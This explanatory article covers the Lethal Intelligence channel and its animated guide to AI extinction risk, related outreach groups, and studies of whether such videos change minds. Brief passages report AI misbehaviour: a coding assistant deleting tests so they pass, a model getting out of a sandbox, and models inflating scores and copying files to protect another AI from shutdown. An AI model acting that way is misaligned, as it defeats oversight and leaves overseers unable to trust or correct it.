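# Lethal Intelligence: its place in public outreach on AI extinction risk, and its reception

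## What is Lethal Intelligence, and what do its animations argue?

Lethal Intelligence is a YouTube channel and website, run by Michael Zafiris, about the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses to human survival. Its main work is the Lethal Intelligence Guide, an animated film that introduces newcomers to the argument that AI is an existential risk, or "x-risk", meaning that it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

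The second half of that definition makes it much broader. In a 2022 talk for a Harvard student group, Joe Carlsmith likewise defined existential risk by the loss of everything humanity might go on to do, not by deaths alone. A world in which people live on but never again decide anything important could therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

The channel is part of what might be called doom-focused media, which includes videos, podcasts and posts whose main message is that AI may cause human extinction. The makers use the word "doom" themselves. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, routinely asks guests for their "P(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In a listener Q&A, he also discussed whether "doomer" is a good term.

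### Origins and output

The earliest dated mentions of the project are in the notes to Shapira's podcast. In the notes to an episode of 1 October 2024, which My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* reproduces, he listed LethalIntelligence.ai among the "Best Doomer Arguments" and described it as a "Directory of people who are good at explaining doom". His notes of 18 December 2024, for a debate with Roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff, mention the film. Both the website and the film could be older than these mentions.

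Shapira's recommendations faintly suggest that the film was new that winter. On 4 November he published his own 15-minute introduction to AI doom and referred listeners to a written primer, a list of arguments, a reference site and a campaign group, but not to the Guide, which he has since recommended repeatedly. In spring 2025 the notes to Doom Debates' *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* directed listeners to it on the channel's YouTube page, and Shapira, in *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, called it "the ultimate introduction to AI x-risk". Shapira and Zafiris now host a programme together, so his praise is a colleague's promotion rather than a review.

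AISafety.com's directory *Media channels*, last updated on 11 March 2026, has a one-line entry for Lethal Intelligence, which it describes as a channel of explainer videos and podcasts on the "lethal dangers of AGI". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) The website seems to serve a different purpose. *Learn why AI safety matters*, a reading list from PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, describes it as a collection of resources on AI risks. That fits Shapira's "directory", and both descriptions suggest that the site gathers explanations, many of them presumably by other people.

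*Warning Shots*, the AI Risk Network's weekly podcast on AI risk news, lists Zafiris as a host alongside Shapira and the former journalist John Sherman, and one set of episode notes introduces him as "Michael (Lethal Intelligence)". Neither these notes nor the directories give his training or profession, or name anyone who works with him or pays for the animation. They also contain nothing about the channel's shorter clips and social media posts.

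### The argument

The Guide is on YouTube, but the written recommendations from Shapira and the directories only label it. They do not describe its narration or visual analogies, or indicate whether it presents extinction as possible, likely or the default outcome.

Zafiris's reasoning is also on record in the notes that The AI Risk Network published with three *Warning Shots* episodes between April and about June 2026. The notes paraphrase his comments on the week's news more often than they quote them. They are not the film's script, so the Guide may well make the case in a different order, with different images and more or less confidence.

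Shapira pictures the general case for AI doom as a train, where each stop is a belief that could lead a sceptic to get off. The stops he put to the commentator Richard Hanania included the beliefs that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, that making AI safe will be fairly easy, that an AI will seek power only if someone programs it to, and that several superintelligent AIs will keep one another in check. A listener has to reject all of them to stay on the train. Zafiris's remarks touch on most of the same points, and they are easier to follow in the order of the stops than in the order of the news.

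**AI surpasses human ability.** Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The *Warning Shots* hosts discuss reaching it through AI that improves AI. A laboratory sets a system to work on its successor, which is better at the same job, and the process repeats until, in Shapira's telling, a single night's run yields years of progress.

Zafiris draws a political conclusion from this. In April 2026 the hosts discussed a White House official's statement that China was copying American models by querying them through thousands of fake accounts. Zafiris answered that once systems can improve themselves, "the difference between American, Chinese, open source - none of this matters". He was speaking of "uncontrolled intelligence". A government that could control a self-improving system would have good reason to care who built one first, so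 his conclusion depends on the claim, discussed next, that nobody could control it.

He also expects AI to have robot bodies. After a Chinese humanoid robot ran a half marathon faster than any human on record, Zafiris argued that the hardware had proved itself and that the software was improving separately and faster. He expects the two to combine in robots that build other robots and run entire physical supply chains, and he does not think that is decades away. This matters to the larger argument because an AI that still needs people to mine, wire and repair things has a reason to keep them around. Shapira and the fitness educator Mike Israetel spent part of their debate on that dependence.

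**Their goals go wrong.** Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. A small failure would be a coding assistant that deletes the tests when a programmer asks it to make them pass. The worry about larger failures arises because developers train a modern AI on large amounts of data until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence about what the training has produced inside it.

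Orthogonality is the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. It counters the hope that a clever enough system would work out what is right. For example, if you reverse a chess program's scoring, it will search for the worst move as skillfully as it used to search for the best.

Zafiris made a version of this point about a criminal investigation in Florida. According to The AI Risk Network, a user had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT about planning a school shooting. The possibility that a smarter AI might refuse did not reassure Zafiris. He argued that intelligence does not automatically bring aligned values, and that a more capable system asked to improve a plan becomes better at improving it, not less willing. The example supports only part of his case, because the bad goal in Florida was a human's and the software went along with it, whereas the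 extinction argument concerns goals that an AI acquires itself.

Another of Zafiris's images comes closer to that. The hosts were discussing reports that OpenAI had put cameras in people's homes to collect training data. He compared this to raising a child on hidden-camera footage, so that the child learns what adults do when they think no one is watching, and later putting that child in charge of the economy. The comparison is about both where an AI's values come from and how much power people give it before checking those values.

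**They gather power.** Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to seek resources, power and their own survival. An AI that schedules trains and one that searches for prime numbers would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Each therefore has some reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off, although nobody gave it either aim. This is the reply to sceptics who think power-seeking has to be programmed in.

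The reply does not depend on malice. At an event on extinction risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held in Washington, a Chinese scientist pointed out that people pave over anthills to build things, without hating ants, and the *Warning Shots* hosts took up the comparison. That week, in response to a plan by the investment company SoftBank for data centres that robots would build and operate, Zafiris brought up an old scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which computing hardware ends up covering the planet's surface without anyone having planned it. With such data centres, the pressure to keep building comes from investors at least as much as from any goal inside a machine, and the notes do not separate the two.

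**People cannot stop them.** Zafiris discusses this point most fully in his recorded remarks, where he describes people handing over control more than AI seizing it. When the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its government operations within two years, Shapira replied that officials already use such tools heavily. Zafiris was less worried about current use than about where it leads. He called agents in government an on-ramp. He argued that their decisions are fairly bounded now but that the ones they could make in three years will not be, and that every function handed to them leaves voters less time to change course.

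He applies the same reasoning to medicine, where he accepts that the benefits are real and says he uses AI for medical advice himself. He said of systems that were outperforming emergency doctors at triage, "Today it's a miracle. Tomorrow we're just along for the ride." He was blunter about air traffic control, citing a 30 per cent rate of "hallucination" (confident false output) for language models in that field. The notes give no source for the figure.

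He argues that money makes stopping harder, because Anthropic's valuation of nearly a trillion dollars creates pressure to ship faster and leave safety until after the next milestone. He also rejects the reassuring comparison with the dot-com crash of 2000, in which the world lost some search engines and online shops. If companies overinvest in building a system that can plan, deceive and improve itself, he expects a failure much harder to recover from than a wave of bankruptcies.

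Zafiris spends a good share of his time on subjects other than extinction, such as wages, which he and Shapira disagreed about at length. Shapira expects AI to make workers more productive and so, on average, better paid, at least until machines can do everything. Zafiris asked how the extra money would reach a person whom AI had made "useless", whether through a basic income or taxes on the companies, and what happens to demand when people who earn nothing stop spending. He raises the same objection to selling household robots to consumers, who would need wages to buy them while robots did the work. A viewer could accept all of these arguments and still put P(doom) near zero. They bear on existential risk only under the wider definition, which includes losing control of the future even if everyone survives.

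### What he wants done, and how sure he sounds

Shapira's show notes regularly link to both the Guide and PauseAI, but that pairing is Shapira's and does not show what the film asks of its audience. On *Warning Shots*, Zafiris has backed slowing things down by imperfect means. In April 2026, when Maine had passed an 18-month moratorium on new data centres and other states were considering similar measures, all three hosts supported adding friction in principle but doubted the mechanics. Zafiris defended the local opponents in particular, pointing out that they bear the burden in electricity, water and land while other people collect the profits. He has less patience with party politics, which he called "the fog machine obscuring the bigger fire" after Sanders's event drew accusations of softness on China.

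The notes to the three episodes contain no P(doom) from Zafiris. He is reported as saying that control is slipping away, the window is narrowing and the robots are not decades off, without giving clear odds. AISafety.com's phrase for the channel, "lethal dangers", doesn't indicate a likelihood either. The same directory's summary of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more definite, saying the book argues that building superintelligence with current techniques "will predictably lead to human extinction". These one-line blurbs are too little evidence to conclude that the Guide is milder than the book.

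## Where does it stand among those who warn the public about AI?

Lethal Intelligence addresses the general public, an audience that AI safety donors long passed over. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), rich technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade into persuading elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention. Making videos for the general public is a newer strategy, and some groups pay established creators to do it. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, sponsored an episode of the popular science show SciShow. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, describes a "massive awareness gap with the public".

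Zafiris has a channel of his own instead, and he was not the first to try that.

### The explainers

Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, was making videos about AI safety years before ChatGPT. He usually covers one idea or research paper at a time, and has made separate videos on orthogonality and instrumental convergence, both of which Zafiris's argument relies on. This format gives him room for definitions, toy examples and objections, but someone who watches a single video may get only one piece of the argument. Miles also published a general introduction in 2021, more than three years before the first known mention of the Guide.

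Rational Animations is closest in form to the Guide. The channel turns essays, stories and research into animated films, many narrated by Miles. One film, made with ControlAI, defines AGI by what a person could do on a computer, then considers what would happen if AI kept improving past that point. The narration says humanity would probably be wiped out, like the species that people drove extinct while busy with other things. It adds that extinction is avoidable, but that people have to act to avoid it.

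AI in Context is a documentary channel presented by Aric Floyd and backed by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its first two films were about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and "MechaHitler", the name that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gave itself in 2025. Afterwards, 80,000 Hours felt that it had been "circling around the central message", and it based another film on Yudkowsky and Soares's book to present a whole argument for existential risk at least once. The Guide had set out to introduce newcomers to that argument before AI in Context released anything. The Guide's subject and medium are therefore no longer unusual, and it now competes with teams that have institutional funding.

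### Interviews, debates and campaigns

John Sherman's interview podcast for the AI Risk Network, *For Humanity*, began in autumn 2023 and is billed as requiring no technical background. Several early episodes combined clips of researchers with Sherman's commentary. In another episode, mothers gave their views on AI and extinction, and episode 64 featured a seventh-grader who worries about AI, along with his mother and his teacher.

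On the podcast, unlike in an animated film, a guest can change the extinction argument and connect it to a cause they already have, as Elena Schlossberg did in May 2026. She had spent 12 years fighting data centres in northern Virginia and had not heard the argument laid out before Sherman put it to her. According to The AI Risk Network, she doubted that a model could become self-aware, but she could imagine people relying on one that set off a catastrophe by mistake. She proposed making technology companies pay for their power lines so that they would build less.

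Sherman is also more definite than Zafiris, putting his P(doom) at 75 to 80 per cent on a timeline of two to five years.

Doom Debates has a different purpose: Shapira, a startup founder and software engineer, hosts the show and argues with people who think he is wrong. He writes in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* that its mission is to lower P(doom) through a media institution for debate that a mainstream audience can follow. He wants everyone to be expected to have a considered position on AI extinction, ideally one that puts the risk at 1 per cent or more. Sceptics get far more room on such a show than in an explainer, although the host is also one of the debaters.

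PauseAI also makes videos and web pages, but uses them to campaign for an international treaty that would stop companies from training the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public has democratic control over them. PauseAI's volunteers protest, hand out leaflets and write to politicians. Its demand is the most specific of any group here, and a viewer can accept everything in the Guide but still disagree with that demand, for instance because they think a treaty would be unenforceable.

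Sherman himself has similar doubts. In early 2026, at PauseCon, a PauseAI training event for volunteers in Brussels, he argued that laws and treaties alone would not be enough. He would rather make unsafe AI bad for business, for instance through local opposition to data centres. He also debated Max Winga of ControlAI on whether campaigners should talk about extinction directly or begin with harms that people already feel.

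That question matters for the Guide, which is aimed at newcomers and opens with extinction. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, a group of advertising and public relations professionals who work on AI risk, told Sherman that Google searches about AI and jobs, children or suicide outnumbered searches about AI extinction. He suggested that "this isn't fair" might be a stronger message than "we're all going to die". But search figures reflect worries people already have, so they may be a poor guide for a film meant to introduce a new one.

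| | Format | Intended audience | Central claim | What viewers are asked to do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal Intelligence | Animated film, clips, directory of explanations | Newcomers | Advanced AI threatens human survival | Unclear for the film; Zafiris favours slowing AI down | Unknown |
| Robert Miles | Technical explainers | Curious viewers willing to follow an argument | Alignment is a hard, unsolved research problem | Understand the problem; consider working on it | Viewers' pledges and grants |
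| Rational Animations | Animated stories and explainers | General YouTube audience | Smarter-than-human AI could cause extinction, which people can still avoid | Learn more | Grants; ControlAI was a partner on one film |
| AI in Context | Presenter-led documentaries | General YouTube audience | People could lose control of AI | Learn more; consider a career in the field | 80,000 Hours |
| For Humanity | Interviews | People with no technical background | AI could kill everyone, perhaps within years | Donate, support campaign groups | Donations |
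| Doom Debates | Debates and interviews | People willing to hear both sides at length | Extinction from AI is likely enough to need urgent debate | Subscribe, donate, support PauseAI | Mostly viewers |
| PauseAI | Protests, lobbying, educational material | Potential volunteers, politicians | Nobody can yet build superintelligence safely | Join, protest, contact politicians | Donations and grants |

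The donations differ a good deal in size. Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, an appeal on the charity crowdfunding site Manifund, lists one viewer's gift of $200,000, three gifts of $10,000 to $20,000 and 74 smaller ones. The total must be between about $268,000 and $381,000, so that viewer gave more than half of it. Sherman received $20,000 on the same site for an earlier nonprofit, Dads Against AGI.

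Sherman's current nonprofit, GuardRailNow, runs the AI Risk Network. On the fundraising page *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, Sherman asked for $300,000 for the nonprofit and had raised $250. The page is one of several ways to give, so it is weak evidence of the network's income. But the small total suggests that raising money for this cause from the general public is harder than finding one rich viewer.

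### How the channels came together

Shapira is the first of these people known to have recommended Zafiris's work, which his show notes were promoting by late 2024. The notes to episode 64 of For Humanity, dated 22 April 2025, included an invitation to "check out our partner channel", meaning Lethal Intelligence. The AI Risk Network did not explain the partnership, which could have been anything from shared production to an exchange of links. The same notes contained requests for monthly donations of $1 to $100 to For Humanity, for support for PauseAI and the protest group Stop AI, and for subscriptions to Doom Debates.

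The three men's joint programme, *Warning Shots*, followed within months. Sherman, Shapira and Zafiris all presented its eleventh episode on 28 September 2025. The programme is weekly, so it probably began around July. That autumn, The AI Risk Network told viewers that episodes were also available on the Doom Debates and Lethal Intelligence channels. Zafiris therefore gains more than he would from a guest appearance, because his own channel regularly gets new material and his partners' audiences hear about it every week.

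The AI Risk Network describes its mission as "AI Extinction Risk Communications for the General Public". Its page for *Coding Is OVER*, an episode from early 2026, placed links for taking action and donating above the news summary, and links to both co-hosts' channels below it. The notes to other episodes direct viewers who want to act to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where Sherman became director of public engagement in 2025. So the programme partly discusses the week's news and partly steers viewers towards campaigns and the hosts' other work.

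Episode 44 appeared around the start of June 2026. It is unclear whether the programme continued into the autumn or whether Zafiris was still presenting it.

### Where the presenters disagree

All three think AI could end humanity, but they often disagree about other things. In episode 44 they argued about wages, with Shapira as the optimist. The dispute began when he said AI assistants would let him start two companies as easily as he could have started one a year earlier. Sherman asked where customers would find the second dollar to spend.

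Sherman then imagined AI putting ninety-five of a hundred doctors out of work. The remaining five would have to compete with unemployed colleagues willing to take less money, so salaries would fall. Shapira partly conceded the point, agreeing that wages rise only where new demand appears, which at the moment mostly means building AI itself. Electricians who wire data centres are earning more, but they are a small and specialised group. He also agreed that the gains end once machines can do everything, a stage he calls gradual disempowerment.

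Sherman's example assumes that people want a fixed amount of medicine. If AI made consultations very cheap, patients might want many more, some still involving a doctor. Shapira's argument depends on that happening in a great many occupations. The AI Risk Network reports no wage data from any of the three that would settle whether it will. The exchange is still more useful to a viewer than a monologue by any one of them, because it shows which assumption the disagreement depends on.

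They also disagree about which news deserves alarm. Zafiris compared home cameras to raising a child on hidden footage, but this did not persuade Shapira, who thinks people worry too much about privacy. He already uses cameras to get AI feedback on his exercises. His main concern is whether people will be able to pause AI at all. In the same episode, Sherman pointed out that motor racing has a caution flag that makes every driver slow down when something is on the track, and none of the three could say who would give that signal for AI.

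A month earlier, episode 40 covered the Pentagon's decision to put AI models on classified networks. Shapira argued that if the government is going to use AI eventually, starting early gives it more time to find the problems. Sherman asked who would notice if a model misbehaved inside a secret system. This is a good objection, since Shapira's argument works only if someone can find the problems.

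Zafiris tends to contribute analogies and a long-term perspective. In April 2026 he described how a researcher left Anthropic's Mythos model running in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and went to eat a sandwich. The model then sent the researcher a message saying it was out. Zafiris compared this to locking a dangerous creature in a laboratory cage, walking to the park and finding it next to you on the bench. He concluded that the system was starting to treat walls as problems to solve. The episode notes don't include whether the researcher had asked the model to try to escape, which heavily affects how well the story supports his conclusion.

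Another episode that month discussed an experiment on seven leading AI models. The researchers told the models that another AI was about to be shut down for poor performance, and all seven schemed to protect it, for example by inflating its scores or copying its files to another server. Zafiris called existing safeguards "Swiss cheese" because instructions on how to behave had not covered a goal that arose from the situation. Shapira thought that the personalities of current models predict little about later ones, and that the trend matters more.

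The two positions are compatible, but they lead Shapira to discount much of the week's evidence and Zafiris to treat each story as an early stage of something much larger. After Oracle dismissed 30 per cent of its staff, Zafiris predicted the biggest wave of social unrest in recorded history. He can also be the more sober of the two. When Shapira recommended backing up personal data and storing a few months' supplies against AI-assisted cyberattacks, Zafiris agreed but noted that private precautions would not help much if the few large companies that everyone depends on went down.

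### What the ties are worth

Cross-promotion brings Lethal Intelligence viewers it might not otherwise reach. It probably brings fewer new viewers than one might expect from three separate channels, because many people who follow one of these men already follow another, and nearly all of them have chosen to listen to programmes about AI doom. A sponsored episode of SciShow, by contrast, reaches people who weren't looking for a programme on that subject.

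The partners' praise is weak evidence of the film's quality. Shapira's first recommendations deserve slightly more weight than his recent ones because he made them months before he and Zafiris had a programme together, when he had less to gain. But even then he was recommending a fellow campaigner's work to people he hoped to persuade, and he did not test the film's claims or set out its weaknesses, as a reviewer would. For Humanity's label "partner channel" is also weak evidence, because it describes a relationship. The hosts criticise one another's arguments on *Warning Shots*, but they have not published a critical assessment of the Guide.

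Shapira also has some influence over funding in the field. He told *Warning Shots* viewers in April 2026 that he was one of six recommenders on the main track of that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme backed by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, with a say over roughly $3 million. He encouraged groups that work on public awareness of AI risk to apply. Nothing indicates that Zafiris applied or received a grant. Still, people who make videos about AI risk have an incentive to stay on good terms with Shapira, which is one more reason to look for judgements of the Guide from outside this circle.

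Zafiris has no known formal link with PauseAI. The group's reading list includes his website, and both of his co-hosts promote the group. Sherman spoke at its conference, and Doom Debates asks listeners to support PauseAI and its American counterpart, PauseAI US, alongside fundraisers for MIRI and the discussion forum LessWrong. PauseAI and the co-hosts made these connections, not Zafiris. He may be a member or a donor without having said so publicly, but his support for slowing AI down does not make him a representative of PauseAI or show that his film endorses its treaty proposal.

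## How have viewers responded, and do such videos change minds?

There is almost no direct evidence of how viewers have responded to Lethal Intelligence. There are no known dated figures for the channel's views or subscribers, and no known threads about it on Reddit, LessWrong or the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. PauseAI includes the YouTube channel in its recommended videos, and Shapira often promotes the Guide, but neither gives audience numbers, so it is unclear whether the film has reached ten thousand people or a million.

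A campaigner's own channel can have a very small audience. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Zafiris relies on his own channel, with some help from *Warning Shots*.

Viewers' comments would be limited evidence of how an audience responded, even if someone collected them. The first AI in Context film had about 35,000 comments by December 2025, or roughly one for every 250 views. People who comment tend to have strong feelings about a video. Someone who gets bored after two minutes, or who changes their mind about AI risk and closes the tab, leaves no comment. Comments from frightened or grateful viewers of the Guide would therefore show that it affected some people, but not what share of its audience they were.

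### What a large audience looks like

AI in Context has published much more about its audience than most channels. In a December 2025 review of its first two films, 80,000 Hours said it had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first, about the *AI 2027* scenario. The film got 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, and brought in about 197,000 subscribers. The second, on MechaHitler, got 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours. By around March 2026, 80,000 Hours put the totals at more than 10 million and 3 million views.

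Dividing the hours by the views gives an average of a little over nine minutes per view for both films, or 29 per cent of the first and 35 per cent of the second. These averages combine people who left within seconds with people who stayed to the end, but they suggest a problem for any long film that builds an argument in steps. Many viewers will hear why AI might become very capable but leave before hearing why it might be dangerous.

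The makers credited the first film's success to its cinematic look, presenter and story, and to constant testing of titles and thumbnails. They also had a newsletter with 500,000 recipients, which few individual creators could match. But the topic probably explains much of the success. A BBC video on the same scenario was also unusually successful, and another YouTuber's version did about eight times as well as her average video. Zafiris could copy the production methods and still reach a far smaller audience with a general introduction to existential risk.

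Recommendations from famous people may matter less than one would expect. Hank Green, a very popular science presenter, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice, but 80,000 Hours saw no noticeable rise in views, though it suspected that he had brought in subscribers. Shapira's and Sherman's recommendations reach far fewer people, but a larger share of those people may follow the link.

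Viewers who commented on the two films mostly praised the production and the presenter, Aric Floyd. Some guessed that he was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect. Complaints included fear-mongering, speculation and too much faith in what language models can do. On the first film, 97.3 per cent of votes were likes, but like the comments, this figure reflects only the viewers who chose to respond.

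80,000 Hours says in its review that "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". It estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. A reader who works on animal advocacy asked what result the films were meant to achieve, and was told that the team had not yet settled on a final measure. If a well-funded organisation with full access to its own viewing data can't tell whether its films change what people do, an outsider has little chance of working it out for the Guide.

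### Counting minutes

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put such channels on a common scale. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for the crowdfunding site Manifund, did most of the calculations, and Austin Chen works there. Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person, which they adjust for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

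Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person counts as 1, and viewers count for more if they have more influence or resources, or are more likely to do something useful. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, though an audience consisting of the US president might score a billion. Qf, for fidelity, combines how important a message is with how well the video conveys it. The average Robert Miles video scores 1, and another video scores 0.25 if you would swap four minutes of it for one minute of Miles. Qm is how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear, from 1 for the ideal message to −1 for its opposite.

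Abramovitch then divided the total by the videos' cost, including the market value of any unpaid time. He found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

The article doesn't discuss Lethal Intelligence, and it is unclear whether the accompanying spreadsheet includes the channel. The formula still helps show what someone would need to know about the Guide. An hour-long film with 100,000 views (both numbers are invented) would have 1.98 million viewer-minutes if people watched 33 per cent of it, as Abramovitch assumed where creators had not supplied their own data. The total would be 720,000 if they watched only 12 per cent, and roughly 900,000 if each view lasted about nine minutes, as with AI in Context.

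The quality scores make an even bigger difference. Suppose the imaginary film has an audience score of 4, the same as Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, and a fidelity score of 0.4. If its message is that AI development should pause, and a donor values that message half as much as the one they would most like to spread, Qm is 0.5. The three scores multiply to 0.8, and at 33 per cent watched the film gets about 1.58 million adjusted minutes. It would match the good channels only if it had cost between about $5,300 and $10,600, including its maker's time, which seems very little for an hour of animation.

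A donor who most favours a message calling for a pause would set Qm at 1. If that donor also rated the audience at 12, as Miles did, the film would score 9.5 million adjusted minutes. The first donor, assuming that viewers watched 12 per cent of the film, would get 576,000. The two results differ more than sixteenfold for the same film and view count.

### What creators objected to

Michaël Trazzi, who publishes interviews and short clips about AI safety, disputed both the data and the scores. He said that Abramovitch had undercounted the minutes people spent watching his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. Correcting that number, while keeping Abramovitch's estimate of Trazzi's costs, raised Trazzi's result from 18 to 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

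He also questioned the assumption that people watch a third of a video. Viewers watched an average of 12 per cent of his own most viewed podcasts, compared with about 40 per cent of a good 12-minute video, so the method probably overstated podcast viewing about threefold. Some podcasts also paid for advertising to gain part of their audience. Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but Trazzi pointed out that this figure covered the institute's whole channel, including short films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast had about 1 million.

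Abramovitch accepted that the institute's figures were uncertain but defended much of the rest. He argued that unpaid creators could be doing something else, so leaving out their time would make new channels look artificially cheap. He didn't mind paid advertising, because it shows up in a channel's costs. That is a reasonable answer about cost, but people shown a video as an ad may pay less attention than people who went looking for it.

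Their dispute over audience scores is harder to settle. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience three times as highly as that of Rational Animations because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three people also told him they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. Trazzi replied that Miles was there earliest and shows his face. By his account, four of the 50 worked on AI safety and the other 46 were regulars at a venue and a weekly social event. A poll like that favours channels that insiders have known for years. It would be weak evidence about a film like the Guide, which is intended for newcomers who would not have been polled.

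The researcher Michael Dickens also objected to the unit itself, because he suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch answered that people rarely act on a clip of under a minute and are more likely to act after a long podcast or a book. Both could be right. The first few minutes might introduce the idea, the next thirty might make it convincing, and a tenth podcast on the same subject might add almost nothing. If so, a long introduction would be worth most to newcomers and least to the listeners of *Doom Debates*, who are the most likely to hear about the Guide.

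### Counting actions

Trazzi (2025) argued in a follow-up post, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, for measuring what viewers do. His main example was "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a video released on 30 May 2025 by the small channel Siliconversations. The trick was to email one's political representatives with a tool ControlAI had built. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views.

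Trazzi compared the Siliconversations video with a longer film that ControlAI made with Rational Animations, which had 1.4 million views. From conversations with people at both organisations, he believed the film had produced many fewer emails. If it produced fewer than 2,000, that would be less than one for every 700 views. He thought this was because Siliconversations spent the entire video asking people to send the email, whereas the film explained AI risk in general.

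The comparison has weaknesses. Regular viewers of Siliconversations may already have been worried about AI, while the Rational Animations audience was much broader. No one tracked what happened to the emails afterwards. Trazzi himself thought it risky to judge videos only by immediate actions, since a video might be the first step towards a career change that takes years. He needed a podcast, a long article and two videos before he felt he had properly understood *AI 2027*. He would therefore compare introductions with introductions, and campaign videos with campaign videos.

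By that standard, the Guide's purpose is to introduce people to the subject, and a low number of emails would not count heavily against it. But an introduction should still lead some viewers to learn more or get involved. Zafiris could learn a good deal by counting how many click through from the film to his website or to a campaign group, but he has not published any such numbers.

### Do people come to believe it?

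The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that studies how to inform the public about extinction risks, tested whether warnings about AI change people's views. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023) reports its ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed and ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, then saw a video or article warning about AI and answered again. On average, 40 per cent moved AI up their list or added it for the first time.

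Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Their average estimate rose substantially after a single item, from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised awareness somewhat more than articles did. However, people who have just watched a warning about AI can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and comparing answers from before and after can't distinguish this effect from a real change of mind.

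The surveys are less useful for comparing one video with another. The share of people whose awareness rose ranged from 26 per cent for the least effective item to 64 per cent for the most effective, but each figure comes from only 50 people, so chance alone could easily move it by 10 points or more. The researchers also didn't study how long the effect lasted. They cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, which would leave an increase of between 3 and 4 points. The responses date from 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and someone who sees the Guide in 2026 has probably already heard many times that AI might be dangerous.

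In later surveys on news coverage, the biggest average rise, 11 points, followed an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. Another *Time* article, co-written by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised the average by only about 4 points, so the magazine's reputation can't explain the gap. Yudkowsky had called for shutting down advanced AI development, and his article is at least some evidence that a blunt message about extinction can change what people believe.

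*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a more recent survey, covers 89 people who attended a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent, and 96 per cent of them thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The 70 per cent figure does not measure how much the event changed their views. The choice of audience also matters, because people who go to hear about that book are not typical. Lethal Intelligence viewers who arrive through *Doom Debates* may resemble them more than the participants in the 2023 surveys do.

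### Whether to begin with extinction

Believing that AI might kill everyone does not necessarily make people willing to act. Trippenbach, who advised Sherman on his podcast to talk about fairness, sets out his reasons at length in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The study tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most.

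They give three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, and may respond by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to what they already believe. People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic even when they can follow each step. And people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. A parent can imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, but nobody has experienced a machine taking over the world. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

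The message test is better evidence than the explanations, which draw mostly on research about other subjects. But a message that ranks last can still have an effect, and doesn't necessarily drive people away. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Many people apparently share this concern but rank it below the cost of living, war or their children's mental health. A film that raised their estimate of the danger by a few points might not change that order.

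One of their own examples, *The Day After*, counts against their argument, because this 1983 television film about nuclear war raised public concern about a catastrophe that had never happened. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. An animated film like the Guide can give viewers pictures of an AI catastrophe but not memories of a similar event. If Trippenbach is right, viewers may put those pictures in the same category as *The Terminator*.

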